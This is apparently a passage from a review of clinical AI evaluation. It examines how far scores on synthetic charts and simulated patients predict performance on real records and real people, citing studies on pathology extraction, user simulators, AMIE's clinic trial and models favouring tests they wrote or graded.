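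The knowledge-derived projects with the most ambitious claims about realism have therefore returned to real charts. Park and colleagues converted MIMIC-IV charts for their physicians to read. Lai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score MIMIC-IV records, so real patients' records passed through a commercial model. PhysioNet allows this only under strict conditions. The data governance statement in Lai and colleagues' paper mentions the data use agreement and the required training, but not how the records reached the model.

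Bringing the synthetic records to the real ones is safer. In the UK, researchers often work with patient data in secure data environments, where approved people work on approved projects and staff check results before they leave. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data* describes the framework behind this, the Five Safes. Ford and colleagues judge the risk of re-identifying patients from de-identified notes there to be very low. A developer could upload a thousand synthetic charts, compare them with a thousand real ones inside the environment, and take out only a table of differences.

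That table can also expose private information. It can safely include the fact that real charts omit the white cell count in 12% of appendicitis cases, if that figure covers hundreds of patients. But an entry showing that the real records include one patient over 100 with a liver transplant, while the synthetic set has none, describes a specific person. If the developer then adds such a patient to the synthetic set, the set will contain a real case.

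## Whether scores on synthetic cases predict performance on real ones

A hospital may use a benchmark score to judge how often a system will be right about the hospital's patients, which of several systems is best, or what mistakes to watch for. A synthetic test can predict one of these well and the others poorly.

Suppose four models all score 15 points higher on synthetic charts than on real ones:

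| Model | Synthetic charts | Real charts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% |
| B | 88% | 73% |
| C | 81% | 66% |
| D | 72% | 57% |

A hospital that wants the best model would pick A from either column. But if it accepts any model that scores at least 75%, A, B and C all pass on the synthetic cases, while B and C would fail on real charts. A hospital that knew about this gap could raise its synthetic pass mark to 90%. But it would have to test on real charts to discover the gap, and the gap might be different for the next model.

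Developers who test face recognition on synthetic faces have the same problem. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) compares synthetic and real scores by correlation, rank order and mean absolute error (the average gap between the two scores). In the table above, the correlation and rank order are perfect but the mean absolute error is 15 points, so reporting only the correlation would hide the gap.

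None of these measures compares the kinds of error a model makes on synthetic and real charts. If model A fails on rare diseases in the synthetic charts but mostly misreads abbreviations in the real ones, a developer who studies its synthetic mistakes will work on rare diseases instead of abbreviations.

### Seven models on synthetic and real pathology reports

Few studies have run the same systems on both synthetic and real clinical text. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, gives full marks on this point even for preliminary evidence, such as a small clinical validation. The papers on Synthetic Hospital, MedDialogRubrics and PatientAgentBench do not report running their models on matching real cases.

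Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*. Their software reads breast cancer pathology reports and fills in a form with 229 possible fields, such as the type of tumour. They tested seven language models on 864 synthetic cases, 445 of which contained the value the model had to find, and then on 90 real reports in which experts had labelled 6,651 values.

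Hart and Bergamaschi report drops of 11.3 to 32.0 percentage points, but they compare accuracy on the synthetic cases with recall on the real ones. Accuracy also credits a model for leaving a field blank when the text has no value for it, which the real test could not score. The table instead gives recall, the share of existing values that each model found, which the paper reports for both sets.

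| Model | Synthetic cases | Real reports | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 |

The models ranked in the same order on the synthetic and real cases, with the smaller DeepSeek model beating the larger one on both. Some of this agreement is luck, since the third and fourth models were only about two cases apart on the synthetic set and 17 values apart on the real one.

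Every model scored lower on real cases, but the weakest lost almost three times as many points as the best, so no single correction would turn the synthetic scores into real ones. Each model missed roughly four to six times as large a share of values on real cases as on synthetic ones. When every model scores above 90% on a synthetic test, the models look more alike than they are.

Some of the synthetic cases were also odd. The printed examples are fragments of text, not whole reports. One gives the tumour site as "At least:. nan. Found number 8", where "nan" is programmers' notation for a missing value. The expected answer was 8 cm from the nipple. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "8 o'clock", a common way to describe a position on the breast, and a pathologist might well have done the same. Mistakes like this are unlikely on real reports. The paper prints no examples of errors on the real reports,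 so it's unclear whether the two sets produced similar errors.

### What messy notes do to a score

Hart and Bergamaschi attribute the drop to the abbreviations, errors and complexity of real reports, but they didn't test these separately. In the error-detection test by Myles and colleagues, GPT-5 also did worse on real hospital notes than on notes derived from exam questions.

*SynthEHR-eviction* describes models that search clinical notes for signs that a patient has lost their home. The models did best on synthetic notes, worse on MIMIC notes, and worst on published case reports. One model's F1 score fell from 0.920 on the synthetic notes to 0.804 on the case reports. The models were trained mainly on synthetic notes, which probably explains part of the drop. Clinicians also use phrases that a language model would be unlikely to write, such as "forced to remove from the rented house".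 But the case reports are edited prose, so messy wording can't be the main reason they were hardest. They mention the eviction only briefly, within a long account of something else.

Synthetic charts can be too clean even when people help make them. For the benchmark Bazgir and colleagues examined, staff acted as clinicians, ordering tests and filling in nursing forms, and the records then went through the same software as real clients' data. The records have the right structure, but staff who follow a script tend to leave fewer irregular gaps. Patient-Zero's bias toward ideal records has a similar effect.

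None of these studies shows how much a particular fault in a chart lowers a model's score, but synthetic charts are well suited to measuring this. A developer could give a model four versions of the chart of Mei Tan, the invented appendicitis patient: complete, without the ultrasound, with a false line about an earlier appendectomy, and in ward shorthand. Any consistent difference in the scores would come from the change. The developer would still need real charts to know how often each fault occurs. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* includes a simulation with planted errors, but cautions that the simulation may not capture the difficulties of real notes.

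### A study that would settle the question

A better study would pair each real chart with a similar synthetic one. Researchers could take 500 real charts inside a hospital's secure environment and have physicians agree on the correct answers to questions about them. For each real chart, the researchers would write a synthetic chart of a patient with the same disease, severity, age group and number of visits. At least ten models would answer the same questions about both sets and be scored the same way, and physicians would classify every mistake by type.

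With 500 charts, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about four points, which is small enough to measure a 15-point gap. With only four models, the synthetic and real sets would rank them in the same order by chance one time in 24, and testing more models would make a chance match less likely.

A third set, made by converting the real charts to the layout of the synthetic ones, would help to explain any gap. Park and colleagues did this conversion before showing real charts to physicians. If models scored as well on the converted charts as on the synthetic ones, the layout and shorthand of the originals would be the likely cause of the gap. If they still scored lower, the cause would be the clinical content. The synthetic charts would also have to stay in the secure environment, because each would be modelled on a real patient.

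### Simulated users and real people

When a language model plays the patient, how well the test predicts real performance also depends on whether people behave like the model. Bean and colleagues at Oxford examined this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study with 1,298 members of the UK public. Participants read a medical scenario and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models for help, while a control group used any sources they liked.

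When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, which was no better than the control group. The researchers also tested the models with simulated patients, but the results did not predict the failures they saw with people.

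Two other comparisons of simulators with people come from customer service and use τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent helps a customer change a flight or return a purchase. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people do 165 of these tasks with an agent that also served 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

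The simulators were easier to help because they gave complete information early and rarely complained. GPT-4o differed from the human participants in several ways:

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Instructing a simulator to act more like a person didn't solve this. When Zhou and colleagues tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. It also predicted the agent's success less accurately. The agent was less successful with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, apparently because those models followed the task instructions poorly.

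The study tested only one agent with human participants, so it can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to clinical conversations. Patients differ from airline customers, but a simulated patient who volunteers every symptom in the first message would make a medical interview easier in the same way.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, show that tests with simulated users can come close to an agent's average success rate with real people but be wrong about which tasks it fails. They chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100% with a simulated user. The agent's simulated average was therefore 50%, and it averaged 45.2% with US participants. But on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on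 those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. These errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the average. Some of the differences are due to chance, because each task had only five simulated runs.

The simulator's predictions were also less accurate for some groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The predictions were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A clinic whose patients speak differently from the simulator could see a similar error, and an overall score would not reveal it.

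### From patient actors to a real clinic

Some medical AI systems have been tested in simulated consultations and then in real ones. Google's AMIE interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier studies with actors playing patients, it diagnosed better than primary care physicians. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it with 100 patients who had urgent appointments at a Boston clinic.

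AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases and ranked it first in 55. Blinded physicians found no significant difference between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the clinic's own staff, but rated the staff's treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had outperformed physicians in the simulations but did not in the clinic. This may have little to do with the switch from simulated to real patients, because physicians in the earlier studies could only type, while those in the clinic could examine the patient, consult the record and read AMIE's interview.

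Physicians rated AMIE's conversations with real patients higher than its earlier simulated consultations, though AMIE now ran on a newer model. Patients rated the conversations lower than actors had rated the simulated ones. Fewer than half of the patients thought the system would keep their information confidential, which matters less to an actor with an invented illness.

Conversations with real patients also had problems that hadn't come up with the actors. In two, the patient wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on file. Seven more failed because of technical trouble on the patient's side or departures from the protocol, and another five failed because the system broke down.

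Comparing patient simulators only with each other can miss ways in which they all differ from real patients. *ClinDEF* (2025) ranked 15 models by diagnostic accuracy, using three different language models to play the patient. The three rankings were almost the same, with correlations of 0.946 to 0.964, which is good evidence that the choice of simulator hardly affects the order. However, if all three simulators are more cooperative than real patients, they could produce the same wrong ranking. Comparisons with human speech often use actors instead of real patients. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares virtual patients with actors' dialogue because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain.

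### Whether a test favours the model that wrote it

A ranking of models can also be wrong if one of them wrote the test. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with those from tests written by people. Models generally did better on their own tests. The average advantage was about 10% of a typical model's score in mathematics (six points if that score was 60%) and about 6% in language understanding.

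Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time. They attribute the advantage as follows:

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model's wrong answers in the answer key | 67% | 80% |
| Its choice of questions | 18% | 11% |
| Its writing style | 15% | 9% |

A model that writes a wrong answer into the answer key will often make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the mistake will be marked correct. Taking the answers from an outside source should therefore remove most of this advantage. Consistent with this, diagnosis and summary scores hardly changed in the rewriting test by Park and colleagues when another model wrote the charts. For tests without an outside source, Yuan and colleagues had several models write questions and correct each other's answers, which raised the average correlation with human-written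 tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

A model's advantage on test cases it wrote grows when it also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models translate texts that the models had written. When an independent program graded the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, this rose to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first. The study mostly used languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara, in which models repeat themselves a lot, so the effect may be smaller for English medical records.

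Changing the model that writes the test cases seems to leave the ranking of other models fairly stable. *RankJudge* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of conversations written by GPT-5.5, and then of conversations written by Opus 4.7. The change mainly affected the rank of whichever model had written the conversations. *EpiQAL* (2026) had DeepSeek regenerate a sample of epidemiology questions that a Qwen model had written. With both model families excluded, the correlations between rankings on the original and regenerated questions were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00 for the three parts of the test. Because of that exclusion, the result doesn't show whether models from the generator's own family gain an advantage.

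Self-preference in grading also affects medical tests. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 real questions from US physicians, then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. All eight favored their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. In 200 simulated consultations, the advantage was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Either advantage could change which of two similar models ranks first. Ansari and colleagues recommend using panels of judges from different model families.

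### Why testers still need synthetic cases

Tests with real patients can't easily cover some kinds of cases. AMIE's trial in Boston excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and AMIE sent no one to an emergency department, so there is no evidence from the trial of how it would handle a real emergency. Supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

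Even without the exclusions, the trial would have been too small to test emergencies reliably. If one conversation in 500 involved an emergency, a trial with 100 patients would have an 82% chance of including none. A synthetic test can include as many emergencies as the developer wants, and no patient is harmed if the system fails. Vatanparvar and colleagues found that the strongest models in PatientAgentBench failed on clinical safety or the accuracy of their actions in only 1% to 3% of cases. Some of these models left out crisis resources in an emergency. At a failure rate of 2%, 1,200 scenarios would produce about 24 failures, while 100 real conversations would produce about two, and possibly none.

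Simulated users can also do things that would be unethical or impractical to ask of patients. In *SIM-UT*, Munns and Meyer (2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots used in India, South Africa and Kenya with more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages. Some of the simulated users were deliberately difficult. Munns and Meyer recommend such tests as standard practice for chatbots already in use.

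A failure on a synthetic case is often strong evidence of a problem, while a pass proves little, because a model that misses a clearly described emergency will probably miss a vaguely described one. But the case itself can be wrong, as with the tumour at "8 o'clock", and the agent in the shopping test succeeded with almost a third of human users on tasks it had always failed in simulation. So someone has to read the failed cases before concluding that the model is flawed.

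Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers compare many systems on simulated users, then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and report whether the ranking changes. Hart and Bergamaschi want regulators and hospitals to require a test on real records labelled by experts before anyone uses a system in care. The test doesn't have to be large. Theirs used only 90 real reports, which was enough to show that a model that scored 90% on synthetic cases would miss more than a third of the values in real ones.
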